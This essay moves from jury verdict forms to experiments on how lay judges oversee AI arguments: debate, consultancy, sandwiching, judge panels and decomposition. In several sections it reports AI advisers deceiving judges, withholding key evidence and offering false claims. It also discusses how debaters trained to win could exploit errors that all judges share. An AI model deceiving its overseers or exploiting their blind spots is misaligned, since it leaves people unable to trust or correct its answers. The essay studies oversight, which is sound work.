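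In their first experiment, 71 people answered the four questions below, slightly shortened here. Proving something in a civil case usually means showing that it is more likely than not.

| Question | Answer the plaintiff needed | Jurors who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the plaintiff prove that the defendant made a defamatory statement against her? | Yes | 48 (68%) |
| Did she prove that the statement injured her? | Yes | 48 (68%) |
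| Did she prove that he made it with malice or reckless disregard for her interests? | Yes | 35 (49%) |
| Did the defendant prove that the statement was true? | No | 59 (83%) |

The form makes clear who has to prove what. The plaintiff must prove three things, but the defendant has to prove that his statement was true, so a juror who can't decide whether it was true should answer "no". The plaintiff wins only if she gets all four answers she needs. Three of those answers had clear majorities and the fourth fell just short, but only 27 of the 71 jurors (38%) gave all four.

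### Combining the votes of several jurors

The doctrinal paradox is a conflict between a group's votes on separate questions and its members' views of the whole case. Iuliano traces it to the Italian legal theorist Roberto Vacca, who described it in 1921. In the standard example, a defendant is liable for breaking a contract only if he had a duty to do something and failed to do it. Three people vote as follows.

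| Juror | Did he have the duty? | Did he fail to perform it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A judge who sees only the majority answers to the first two questions will find the defendant liable, though two of the three jurors think he isn't. If there is a third requirement and each juror rejects a different one, every requirement still has two votes out of three, so the judge will find the defendant liable when no juror would have.

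The defamation experiment came very close to being a real example. If one more of the 71 people had found malice, a majority would have given the answer the plaintiff needed on each of the four questions, but at most 28 people would have given the needed answer on all four.

The paradox can't arise if every answer has to be unanimous, because each juror then supports every requirement. Federal civil juries must normally be unanimous, but many states accept a large majority. In Spain, a finding against the defendant needs seven votes out of nine, so if the jury makes two such findings, as few as five jurors may accept both. The Spanish jury also votes on guilt, which could expose the problem. Partly for this reason, Iuliano recommends general verdicts with written questions, in which the jurors also state their own conclusion.

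However, separate votes can be a better guide to the truth than the jurors' overall conclusion. Suppose that three jurors each answer any question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If the defendant had the duty and failed to perform it, majority votes on the separate questions produce the right result about 80% of the time, and a majority vote on liability only about 70%. If only one of the two is true, separate votes wrongly produce liability about 9% of the time, and a vote on liability about 7%. In this example, voting separately leads the jury to accept many more valid claims and only slightly more invalid ones.

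If several raters score an AI system's answer item by item, the answer can likewise pass every item by majority vote even though most raters would reject it as a whole. A developer can detect this by also asking each rater for an overall judgment.

### Combining one juror's doubts

The conjunction problem can affect a single juror. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 70% chance that a driver was careless and a 70% chance that the crash caused the plaintiff's back pain. Both are more likely than not, so the juror answers "yes" to both questions and the judge finds for the plaintiff. If the two are independent, though, the probability that both are true is

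0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

The juror therefore thinks the whole claim is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed. With three independent requirements at 70% each, the probability of success falls to about 34%. Iuliano discusses a related puzzle, the lottery paradox, and notes more generally that yes-or-no answers don't show the judge how confident the jurors were.

Requirements often aren't independent. If two requirements are each 70% likely to be met and both depend on whether the same witness is honest, they may be met or unmet together, and the probability that both are met could be as high as 70%. If they tend to exclude each other, it could be as low as 40%. A judge who sees only two "yes" answers can't tell which is the case.

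A general verdict doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, because judges usually tell jurors to apply the standard of proof to each requirement. Kevin Clermont, a legal scholar whom Burd and colleagues cite, argues that jurors should decide this way. One defence of this approach compares complete accounts of what happened. In the crash example, there is a 49% chance that the plaintiff's account is true, a 21% chance that the driver was careless but did not cause the pain, a 21% chance that he caused it without being careless, and a 9% chance that he was neither careless nor the cause. Her account is more than twice as likely as any single alternative, but there is a 51% chance that she does not deserve to win.

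A long technical answer in which every step has to be right can be much less likely to be correct than any single step. If an answer has ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being correct, the whole answer has only about a 60% chance of being correct. A rater who scores each step separately can therefore reasonably approve every one and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

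### Experiments on verdict forms

Elizabeth Wiggins and Steven Breckler published one of the few earlier experiments in 1990. Participants watched a filmed defamation trial and gave either a general or a special verdict. The type of verdict had little effect on whether they found the defendant liable, but those who gave special verdicts awarded higher compensatory damages, the money to cover the plaintiff's losses. Nepveu adds that these participants better understood which side had to prove what, but were no better at applying it to examples. Wiggins and Breckler suspected that jurors could see how each answer would affect the outcome and let their overall impression of the parties guide them.

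In *Verdict Format on Trial* (Vanderbilt Law Review, 2026), Sood studied criminal cases by having some participants give only a general verdict and others answer a series of questions first. According to Burd and colleagues' summary, the questions did not improve participants' understanding of the law in the first experiment, but participants who answered them acquitted more often. In the second, about a mercy killing, participants who gave only a general verdict were more likely to convict the defendant of a lesser crime, but only if he was a White or Black Christian, not if he was Muslim. The effect of a verdict form may therefore depend on who is on trial as well as on the type of case.

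In the first experiment by Burd and colleagues, 267 people read a summary of the maid's case and decided alone. Each used a special verdict, a general verdict, or a general verdict with written reasons, given either before or after deciding. The special verdict led to liability in 38% of cases. The published totals imply that about 76% of the people in the other three groups found for the plaintiff. Participants rated the strength of the two sides' cases similarly whichever form they used, so the form seems to have changed how they turned their views into a verdict more than the views themselves.

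The second experiment used a 75-minute recorded trial, after which groups deliberated over Zoom. The abstract mentions 292 mock jurors, but the final sample was 220 people in 49 juries.

| Form | Found for the plaintiff | Found for the defendant | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| General verdict | 5 juries | 9 juries | 8 juries |
| Special verdict with written reasons | 2 juries | 25 juries | Not possible |

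Before deliberating, 43% of jurors in the general verdict groups and 48% in the special verdict groups favoured the defendant, so the two sets of juries started from similar positions. Of the 27 juries with special verdicts, 17 found no defamatory statement, which was enough to settle the case. Jurors who used special verdicts were more confident in their group's verdict.

This experiment can't isolate the effect of separate questions, because the special form also changed two other things. Juries using it had to explain their answers and could decide by majority, whereas juries giving general verdicts had to agree unanimously within 30 minutes. The researchers left the eight undecided juries out of their main comparison and found a difference that was only just statistically significant. If all eight would have found for the defendant under majority voting, the comparison would be 5 of 22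 juries against 2 of 27, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

Neither experiment shows which form is more accurate. The researchers suggest that special verdicts may be less fair to plaintiffs, because they chose an ambiguous case in which they might have expected each side to win about half the time. But an even split among jurors wouldn't show which side should win, and in the first experiment the special verdict's 38% was closer to half than the other groups' 76%.

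Eight of the people who used the special verdict in the first experiment found that the employer had made a damaging statement, that it had injured the maid and that he had not proved it true, but they did not find malice or reckless disregard. The rules they had received required one or the other, so the maid should lose. People with general verdicts may have overlooked that requirement, in which case those with special verdicts applied the law more faithfully. Or the eight may have wanted her to win without realising that their answer on malice would defeat her claim. To find out which form is more accurate, researchers would need a case in which legal experts agree on the correct answer to every question.

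Lawyers also disagree about whom special verdicts help. Burd and colleagues report that most civil litigators in Sood's research thought it depended on the case, while those who chose a side said that special verdicts generally favour the defence. David Lombardero, a legal commentator, argued in 1995 that they may favour plaintiffs, because when a claim has several requirements, jurors can't reject it all at once. Sood's wider survey, *Reaching a Verdict* (2023), covered more than 1,600 members of the public and legal professionals. Prosecutors were the group most opposed to adding written questions in criminal trials. This is surprising because courts usually avoid such questions to protect defendants.

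### Why jurors may not keep the questions separate

According to the story model, which the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed in the 1980s and 1990s, jurors turn the evidence into a story and then choose the verdict that best fits it. In the maid's case, one juror might picture an employer who would rather ruin a servant's reputation than admit a mistake. Another might picture an honest man who told a club what he had noticed. Each story includes a view of the employer's motives, so a juror may have decided whether he acted with malice before seeing the verdict form.

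Pennington and Hastie found that mock jurors reached decisions more in line with the evidence, and felt more confident, when they heard it in the order of the events than when researchers sorted it by legal issue. This is a reason not to split up the evidence itself, but a weaker reason to avoid special verdicts, since jurors usually see the questions after hearing the witnesses, when they have already had a chance to form a story of what happened.

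Stories can also lead jurors astray. Burd and colleagues cite research in which mock jurors recalled evidence that nobody had presented, because it fitted their account of the case. The legal scholar Dan Simon describes a wider process he calls coherence-based reasoning. People use facts to reach a conclusion, but as they begin to prefer it, they also reinterpret the facts to support it. A juror who starts to believe the maid may come to see her employer's remarks as more malicious and his explanation as weaker, until the case looks much clearer than it did at first.

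If jurors reason in this way, their answers to separate questions aren't independent pieces of evidence. In the defamation experiment, 38% of people answered all four questions for the plaintiff, compared with the roughly 19% expected if each person's answers had been unrelated. This is only weak evidence of bias, because the questions overlap in meaning. For example, someone who finds no defamatory statement has little reason to say that the statement caused an injury.

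Asking for reasons may not solve the problem. People are often poor at identifying what influenced them, and jurors who explain a decision they have already made may just defend it. In an experiment with judges in China, writing reasons before deciding reduced the effect of emotion, but writing them afterwards did not. Burd and colleagues found no benefit from asking for reasons earlier, but their case stirred little emotion, so there may have been little effect to reduce.

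### Forms that confuse jurors

Even careful jurors can give inconsistent answers if the form is confusing, as in the groundwater trial that Lempert studied. In an invented example, a form asks when chemicals from a factory first reached a well, when the factory was first negligent, and whether negligence caused the first contamination. The jury answers 1973, 1975 and "yes", which is inconsistent because the contamination began before the negligence. The jurors may have meant that negligence made existing pollution worse, but the form had no place for them to say so.

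*Why juries struggle with medical malpractice cases* (Lazarus, 2026) describes a Philadelphia trial in which a juror stood up during the reading of the verdict and told the judge, "I think I misunderstood your question." Most misunderstandings are probably less visible. A judge can notice when two answers contradict each other, but jurors can also give consistent answers that don't reflect what they meant.

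Fang (2014), in *12 Confused Men*, proposes verdict forms laid out as flowcharts to reduce inconsistent answers. Jurors who find no defamatory statement would follow an arrow to the end of the form, skipping the questions about injury and malice. This prevents some contradictions but gives great weight to the questions near the top. In the second defamation experiment, where juries were also told to stop after a "no" to the first question, most never had to decide whether the employer had acted with malice.

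Lawyers also argue over the wording and number of questions, as they did in the lawsuit over Japanese televisions. A form that requires many separate findings gives the defence more chances to win, while a broad question lets jurors pass over weak points in the plaintiff's case.

### Telling jurors what their answers will lead to

In 1890 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided that judges who used special verdicts must not tell jurors how their answers would affect the outcome. The court reasoned that jurors who know the effect may decide who should win and then fill in the form to match. Other states followed, and Schaffer reports that the rule remained the consensus until the 1970s.

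The rule against telling jurors the legal effect of their answers caused problems in lawsuits over shared fault. Under a 1931 Wisconsin law, a plaintiff who was at least as much to blame as the defendant received nothing. Juries often divided the blame equally, sometimes as a compromise, without realising that this would leave the plaintiff with nothing. Wisconsin kept the rule but changed its fault law in 1971, so that a plaintiff who was exactly 50% to blame could recover half of her losses.

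Idaho's supreme court took the opposite approach in 1978, allowing judges to tell jurors the effect of their answers unless the explanation would be confusing. It reasoned that jurors who don't know the effect will guess, often wrongly. By 1981, eight states had changed the rule for such cases through statutes or rules of procedure.

Schaffer preferred the Wisconsin rule and described two cases in which informed jurors seemed to adjust their answers. In Kansas, a judge told jurors that the plaintiff would receive nothing if he was 50% or more at fault, and they put his share at 49%. In Minnesota, a jury found the plaintiff 35% at fault and set her damages at $75,000, which would have left her with $48,750. The judge suspected that the jurors wanted her to receive the full $75,000, and explained that the court would reduce the award. They kept the same division of fault but raised the damages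 to $116,000, which would leave her with $75,400 after the reduction.

The Minnesota jurors may have inflated her losses to get the result they wanted, or they may have corrected a misunderstanding. If they had already subtracted her share of the fault when they wrote $75,000, the court would have subtracted it twice, a mistake that Schaffer discusses elsewhere in the article. In that case, the explanation would have made their answer more accurate.

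Jurors think about consequences even when they aren't told what those will be. Some states let jurors find a defendant "guilty but mentally ill". Matthew Dale Kim argues that jurors choose this verdict because they mistakenly believe it will lead to psychiatric care, according to Death Penalty Focus in *While we're on the subject*. Epps and Ortman, in *The Informed Jury*, object more generally that criminal juries authorise punishment without knowing what it will be.

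The case for not telling jurors how their answers affect the outcome is strongest for a plain question of fact, such as whether a traffic light was red. It is weaker when jurors divide blame, which is partly a value judgment, especially if they are likely to guess the effect wrongly. The same choice could arise with raters of AI answers if a developer combined their scores by a rule they hadn't seen.

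Burd and colleagues think the people who used special verdicts in their experiments probably didn't understand what their answers would lead to. But the forms told them to award damages only if they had given all four answers the plaintiff needed, so an attentive juror could have worked out the outcome. The researchers suggest asking jurors in future experiments which verdict they believe they have returned. The replies would help distinguish jurors who knowingly rejected a claim from those who rejected it by accident.

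## Experiments with lay judges of AI arguments

Researchers test how well lay judges handle AI arguments by asking people without the relevant knowledge questions with known answers and counting their mistakes. Subjects have included short stories, computer programs, surgery and COVID-19. In some experiments the lay judges were nearly as accurate as people who knew the material, and in others they did little better than chance.

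### Web searches and hidden stories

A lay judge who doubts an expert can try to look the answer up. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues tested how well this works with GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. People with doctoral training in the subject got 65% right. People with doctoral training in a different subject got 34%, although they could use the web and typically spent more than half an hour on each question. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%, so even with searching, the second group closed less than a quarter of the gap between guessing and the specialists' score.

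Debate might help where searching fails, because each debater has a reason to show the judge what the other leaves out. But in the first trials, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that one or two turns of argument did not help people answer hard questions about a story they had no time to read in full.

Michael and colleagues let the argument run longer. Their judges answered questions about science fiction stories they had not read, choosing between one right and one wrong answer. Two debaters who had read the story defended the two answers. The debaters could show the judge short quotations, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could question both debaters and decided when to stop. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debating team, standing in for future AI systems that argue well. The experiment also included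 consultancies, in which one person defended a single answer, which was wrong half the time.

Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so judges weren't simply reading most of it piece by piece.

Consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than the two debaters combined. But a dishonest consultant could leave out the passage that would settle the question, and no opponent was there to supply it. Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of all the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

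The mistakes in debates had other causes. In 46% of them, the honest debater did not use important evidence from the story, much as the defence in Lempert's asbestos case never explained that the disease varies. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument. In 25%, the judge ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other, but a developer could easily forbid judges from doing this.

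The researchers also tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in place of the students. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, so debate no longer had an advantage. GPT-4 was bad at lying, and judges did better when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). This is probably because a judge who catches an adviser in a clumsy lie knows its answer is wrong, but an honest adviser can't fully prove that it isn't lying.

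Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to make debates more accurate and consultancies less accurate. Their comparison of student debaters with GPT-4 fits this, though the six-point difference between the two kinds of debate could be due to chance. Akbir Khan and colleagues found stronger support in 2024, using AI debaters and the same kind of hidden story. Human judges of these debates reached 88% accuracy, against 60% for people who answered without the story or any arguments. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. Reviewing this work in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note that more persuasive consultants had the opposite effect, because judges agreed with them more often whether or not they were right.

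### When the debaters have no secret text

In these experiments, the only advantage the debaters certainly had over the judge was access to a document the judge could not see. A few well-chosen quotations could remove much of that advantage. A surgeon's advantage over a patient, however, comes from years of training, which quotations cannot convey.

Kenton and colleagues examined this difference across many tasks, including mathematics and programming. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy throughout. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but the results were mixed when there was no hidden text. The judges were AI models, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about people. It raised the possibility that debate had helped earlier judges mainly by giving them facts they lacked, and would help much less when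 judges had the facts but couldn't follow the reasoning.

Computer code is a good test because a judge can see the whole program and still not understand it. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two small trials in which five non-programmers judged which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. Either one AI model (a consultancy) or two (a debate) advised them, and they could search the web. In the first trial, which used easy programs and a version of GPT-4, judges were right in 8 of 10 debates and all 10 consultancies. In the second, which used harder programs and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, they were right in 8 of 10 debates and 9 of 10 consultancies.

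The post's author does not count these figures as a negative result for debate, although they look like one. Judges who are right in 19 of 20 consultancies have almost nothing to gain from a second adviser. The experiment also needed an adviser who could deceive, and the researchers couldn't get one. A GPT-4 consultant defending an impossible output claimed that the program performed a "metaphorical analysis of sentence beginnings". Claude refused when the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and sometimes switched to the correct side. In another session a model told the judge that 14 was less than 5. On the harder programs, the honest models also made mistakes.

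In the trials, one lay judge who couldn't code reached the answer by working through a program by hand, step by step. Others noticed an adviser contradicting itself or refusing to explain a number. The judges made little use of the search engine and didn't know enough to know what to look up. They sometimes searched for the name of a variable, which the programmer had made up and which meant nothing outside that program.

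### Knowing when to defer

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined a trial of sandwiching by Bowman and colleagues, in which people consulting a chatbot outscored both the chatbot and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues suspected that many participants had simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. A person and a chatbot can score well together this way without the person checking any of the chatbot's answers.

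Suppose a rater has to answer 100 questions with two possible answers each. She knows 30 of the answers and guesses the other 70, so on average she gets 65 right alone. The model gets 70 right, including 21 of the 30 she knows and 49 of the 70 she doesn't. If she answers her 30 and accepts the model's answers to the others, the pair gets 30 + 49 = 79, more than either gets alone. She still lets through all 21 of the model's mistakes on the 70 questions where she needed help, even though the higher score looks like successful oversight.

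If a better model correctly answers the 30 questions she knows and 56 of the other 70, it scores 86 by itself. The pair also scores 86, so she no longer adds anything to the score.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that participants who got a specialised exam question right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, while those who got one wrong had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people had sent no messages at all. For questions about a long story, which nobody could have known beforehand, conversation length made no difference to accuracy. People following the rule would produce this pattern, but people also ask more about questions they find hard, so the pattern doesn't prove that participants were following it.

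Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects where few participants would know the answers: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. They compared their procedures with open consultancy, in which the model gives the answer it favours. Open consultancy is harder to beat than an adviser who is wrong half the time, because participants will do fairly well just by believing a fairly accurate model.

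In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Its initial answers were right on three of the four. Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, so talking to the model helped them, but they would have reached 75% by accepting its initial answers. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both sides before the conversation. They reached 73% and the others 69%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

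One hopeful result was that, on the questions the model had got wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than people who had not. Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which a participant had reached the right answer despite the model's initial mistake. In 40 of them, the participant had drawn out contradictions, pieced together the answer by asking in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model had changed its answer. If a model never contradicted itself, such a questioner would have much less evidence of its mistakes.

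The second experiment gave lay judges nearly ideal conditions. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. Participants read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes doing their own research. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. A separate group of ten people had only the web.

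| Method | Answers right |
|---|---|
| Accepting GPT-4's answer without checking | 75% |
| GPT-4's answer, then web research | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and its research questions, then web research | 73% |
| Web research alone (10 people) | 73% |

Doing research did not produce better scores than simply believing the model. Scores varied widely among the ten people who worked without AI. Two scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored below 60%. With only ten people, it is hard to know whether the model's answer held back the best participants in the main experiment or the smaller group happened to include two unusually good ones.

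Participants learned something from their research, since they moved towards the model's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. But on average, they were more confident in the model's wrong answers after 20 minutes of trying to check them than before they began. If they had interpreted what they found correctly, their average confidence in the wrong answers would have fallen.

The participants' explanations suggest what happened. One took it as confirmation that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Finding no objection is good evidence only if you would probably have found one had it existed. A freelancer who searches for problems with a surgical answer and finds none may therefore have learned almost nothing, whereas a surgeon would have learned a good deal. The model's research questions did little to help. Specialists thought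 that only 39% of the questions attached to its wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

Recchia and colleagues say that we can learn little from these results about stronger procedures, such as a debate over several rounds. But they knew of no published experiment in which people judging a leading model had done better with any oversight procedure than with open consultancy. Most of the evidence for debate comes from comparisons with an adviser who had to defend an assigned answer.

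### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19 as the topic because many people have strong feelings about it, unlike an unfamiliar science fiction story. They screened 650 people and picked 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges assessed specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. A person with sensible general views could still get many of these wrong. Copies of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, advised the judges, citing reference sources and answering their questions over three rounds.

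| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that it helped mainstream judges most, because its advantage over consultancy was about 15 points for them and about 5 points for sceptics. These advantages differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

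When a consultant argued against a correct answer, 60% of the mainstream judges who held it abandoned it, compared with 39% of sceptics. Across both groups, judges moved to the consultant's side more often when the consultant was right (75%) than when the consultant was wrong (51%). They therefore had some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones, but not enough to make up for a consultant who was wrong half the time.

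Debate also made judges' confidence a better guide to whether they were right than consultancy, in which a judge talks to a single adviser. One measure of this is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a judge gives and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and someone who always answers "50%" scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they would have scored better by always answering "50%".

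The same 68 people judged all 448 debates and 448 consultancies in the experiment, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of sessions. In the published version, Rahman and colleagues added claims about climate change and reported that debate had an advantage of 4 to 10 points over consultancy across the two subjects.

### The largest experiment with human judges

Carro and colleagues tested weaker opinions on subjects that most people know little about. They chose ten scientific and technical developments, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and quantum computers, and wrote ten pairs of specific statements about each. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement of a pair in three turns of up to 100 words. Across five experiments, 507 people each judged one session and agreed not to use the internet, books or chatbots.

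Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the question it was about, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. Among the 80 people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The starting figure of 41.3% is below the roughly 50% expected from guessing because of how the researchers wrote the questions and balanced the judges. Before the specific question, each participant chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with the true and the false general belief, and they wrote each false specific statement to fit the false general belief. Somebody who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will naturally prefer the false statement that the United States did exploratory research in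 the 1970s and gave up. The true statement, that it banned supersonic passenger flights, makes no sense to them.

Only 9 of the 45 people with a false general belief (20.0%) began with the right specific answer, compared with 29 of the 47 with a true one (61.7%). Overall, 38 of the 92 (41.3%) began with the right answer. The people with a false belief were reasoning sensibly from it rather than guessing.

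Because accuracy started at only 41%, it could improve without good judgment. If a debate just confused all the judges into guessing again, accuracy would rise to about 50%. A better test is how many judges changed their minds in each direction, which readers can calculate from the published percentages.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Began with the right answer | 38 people | 41 people |
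| of whom changed to the wrong one | 4 (11%) | 18 (44%) |
| Began with the wrong answer | 54 people | 39 people |
| of whom changed to the right one | 19 (35%) | 16 (41%) |

People who read a debate were about three times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one, so they weren't just confused. People who spoke to a consultant gave up right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. Their average confidence also rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, though they were no more accurate.

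The result is still modest. Most people who began with the wrong answer kept it after the debate. Those with a false general belief ended at 44.4% accuracy, which is below chance. With only 92 judges, both the final accuracy of 57.6% and the gap of about nine points between the final scores for debate and consultancy could be due to chance. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them. Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, with an accuracy of 58.4%, not significantly better than chance.

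Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model than the debaters, chose the right statement about 85% of the time before seeing any debate. Participants would have done far better by asking it and believing its answer than by reading the debate. This doesn't make debate useless, because debate is meant to help when nobody knows whether a model is being honest. But a developer who already had good reason to trust the model on such questions would lose accuracy by letting lay judges overrule it.

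Judges' confidence partly predicted their accuracy. Across the debates, 61.3% of all judgments were right, compared with 74.0% of those in which the judge's confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85, which just over a quarter of the judgments met, increased accuracy only to 75.0%.

### Adding up several judges

A developer who can't find better judges can hire more of them. The classic argument for doing so is the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785. It assumes that the question has two possible answers, that each judge is right with the same probability p, and that the judges' mistakes are independent. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single judge, and the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If p is below one half, a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

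A majority of three is right if all three judges are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time (0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648). If each is right 40% of the time, that falls to about 35%.

Independence is the hard condition to meet. Suppose that in a quarter of all debates, the dishonest side finds an argument that fools every lay judge. In the rest, each judge is right 80% of the time, independently of the other judges. A single judge is still right in 60% of debates overall (0.75 × 0.8). The table compares the two situations.

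| Number of judges | Majority right if mistakes are independent | Majority right if all share an error in a quarter of debates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 67% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |

The difference is small with only a few judges. With many, voting removes individual errors but not shared ones, so accuracy can never exceed 75%. A developer who tested panels of three or eleven judges would not see this limit. Training would also teach an AI debater to exploit the shared errors, because an argument that fools every judge wins more reliably than one that fools a few.

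Carro and colleagues applied voting to judgments they had already collected. They sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had all read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to the votes of more confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest of any of their procedures with human judges.

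However, most of the improvement came from reading the debate. In the three experiments that supplied the votes, individual judges were right about 59% of the time after the debate. By Condorcet's formula, three independent judges with that accuracy would reach about 63%, almost exactly what majority voting achieved. So voting probably added around four points. Weighting by confidence added less than three more, a difference of two groups out of 72.

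After the debate, the majority was right 83.3% of the time in groups where most members had begun with the true general belief, and 41.7% of the time in groups where most had begun with the false one. Adding more people with the same false belief would probably make such a group less accurate.

The same problem can affect AI judges. Carro and colleagues found no significant improvement when they enlarged panels of Claude Sonnet 4 from three judges to seven. Panels of different models may also be less independent than they seem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* proposes a measure of how much models' mistakes overlap, and reports that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

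In another experiment, judges talked to each other instead of just voting. After reading a debate, 127 people discussed it online in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 52.0% before the debate, 63.0% after it and 62.2% after the discussion, but their confidence kept rising, from 66 to 71. Another 105 people each talked with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

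Real juries talk for hours or days, so a few minutes of typing to strangers is a poor test of deliberation in general. These groups also had no new evidence to discuss, and if nobody in a group knows whether a claim is true, they can't find out by talking about it. Votes from separate judges are cheaper to collect, and voting separately at least doesn't make people more confident without good reason.

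### Checking a step or trusting the speaker

The experiments differ in how much the judge could verify without relying on a debater's word.

| Task | What the judge could check | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories, student debaters | Genuine quotations | 84% | 74% |
| Hidden stories, GPT-4 debaters | Genuine quotations, but fewer and often repeated | 78% | 80% |
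| Short programs | Individual steps of the code | 80% | 95% |
| COVID-19 claims | Whether cited evidence seemed to support the argument | 70% | 60% |
| Unfamiliar technology | Whether the argument hung together | 58% | 49% |

Judges did best where they could inspect a quotation or work through a step. The table can't show that this was the reason, because the tasks differed in other ways. For instance, judges of the stories had no prior opinions, while half the judges of unfamiliar technology held a false belief that pointed to the wrong answer. The figures for programs come from only 20 sessions of each kind, with advisers who lied unconvincingly.

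The details of the experiments make the explanation more plausible. The judge can read and understand a quotation from a hidden story, and the software guarantees that it is genuine. The judge has to trust the debaters only to find the right passage, which two opponents who both want to win will usually do. Similarly, a judge who has never written code can still check a step in a program, such as whether 14 is less than 5.

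A judge with access to evidence also needs to know which evidence matters. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment could use the whole internet. One of the Lojban questions offered two translations that differed by a single word, one meaning to weep and the other to cry out, and anyone with a dictionary could choose between them. But many of the questions about law and surgery had no such check, or had one that only a specialist would have thought to look for. On those questions, participants relied on their knowledge that the speaker was usually right.

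Judges who can check nothing outside the debate can rely only on its internal consistency, which can mislead them. In the debate about supersonic aircraft, the copy of Claude defending the true statement argued that the United States had restricted a working market when it banned supersonic flights in 1973. It also mentioned that Concorde, the supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. An attentive judge might well have noticed that 1973 came before 1976 and sided with the opponent, who was wrong. A web search would have shown that Concorde carried passengers for 27 years.

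## Breaking a technical claim into questions people can check

Human judges of AI debates did best when they could inspect a quotation or work through one step of a program. In decomposition, the debaters try to reduce every dispute to a check like these. They narrow a large claim until one small question is left, and the judge answers only that question.

### How a debate narrows a dispute

Suppose an AI system reports that a company's 1,024 invoices add up to $3,200,000, and the judge has no time to add them up. One debater, the defender, argues that the total is right, and the other, the challenger, argues that it is wrong. The debate could go as follows:

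1. The defender splits the claim in two, saying that the first 512 invoices come to $1,500,000 and the rest to $1,700,000.
2. The challenger picks the half it disputes.
3. The defender splits that half in the same way, and they continue until one invoice remains.
4. The judge looks at that invoice. If it shows the amount the defender gave, the defender wins. Otherwise the challenger wins.

If the claimed total for a thousand invoices is wrong, a challenger can trace the error to a single invoice. The invoices are split in half, each half is given a claimed total, and the challenger picks a half whose total is wrong to be split again. A computer can check that the halves add up to the total. If they do and the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, so the challenger can always find one. This takes ten rounds for a thousand invoices and only twenty for a million.

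Jurors answer every question on a special verdict form, but here the judge answers only one, about a single invoice, and never sees the other 1,023. If that invoice is right, the judge accepts the total because the challenger had every incentive to find a mistake and didn't find one. The judge therefore relies on the challenger being able to find any mistake that exists.

### How little the judge has to read

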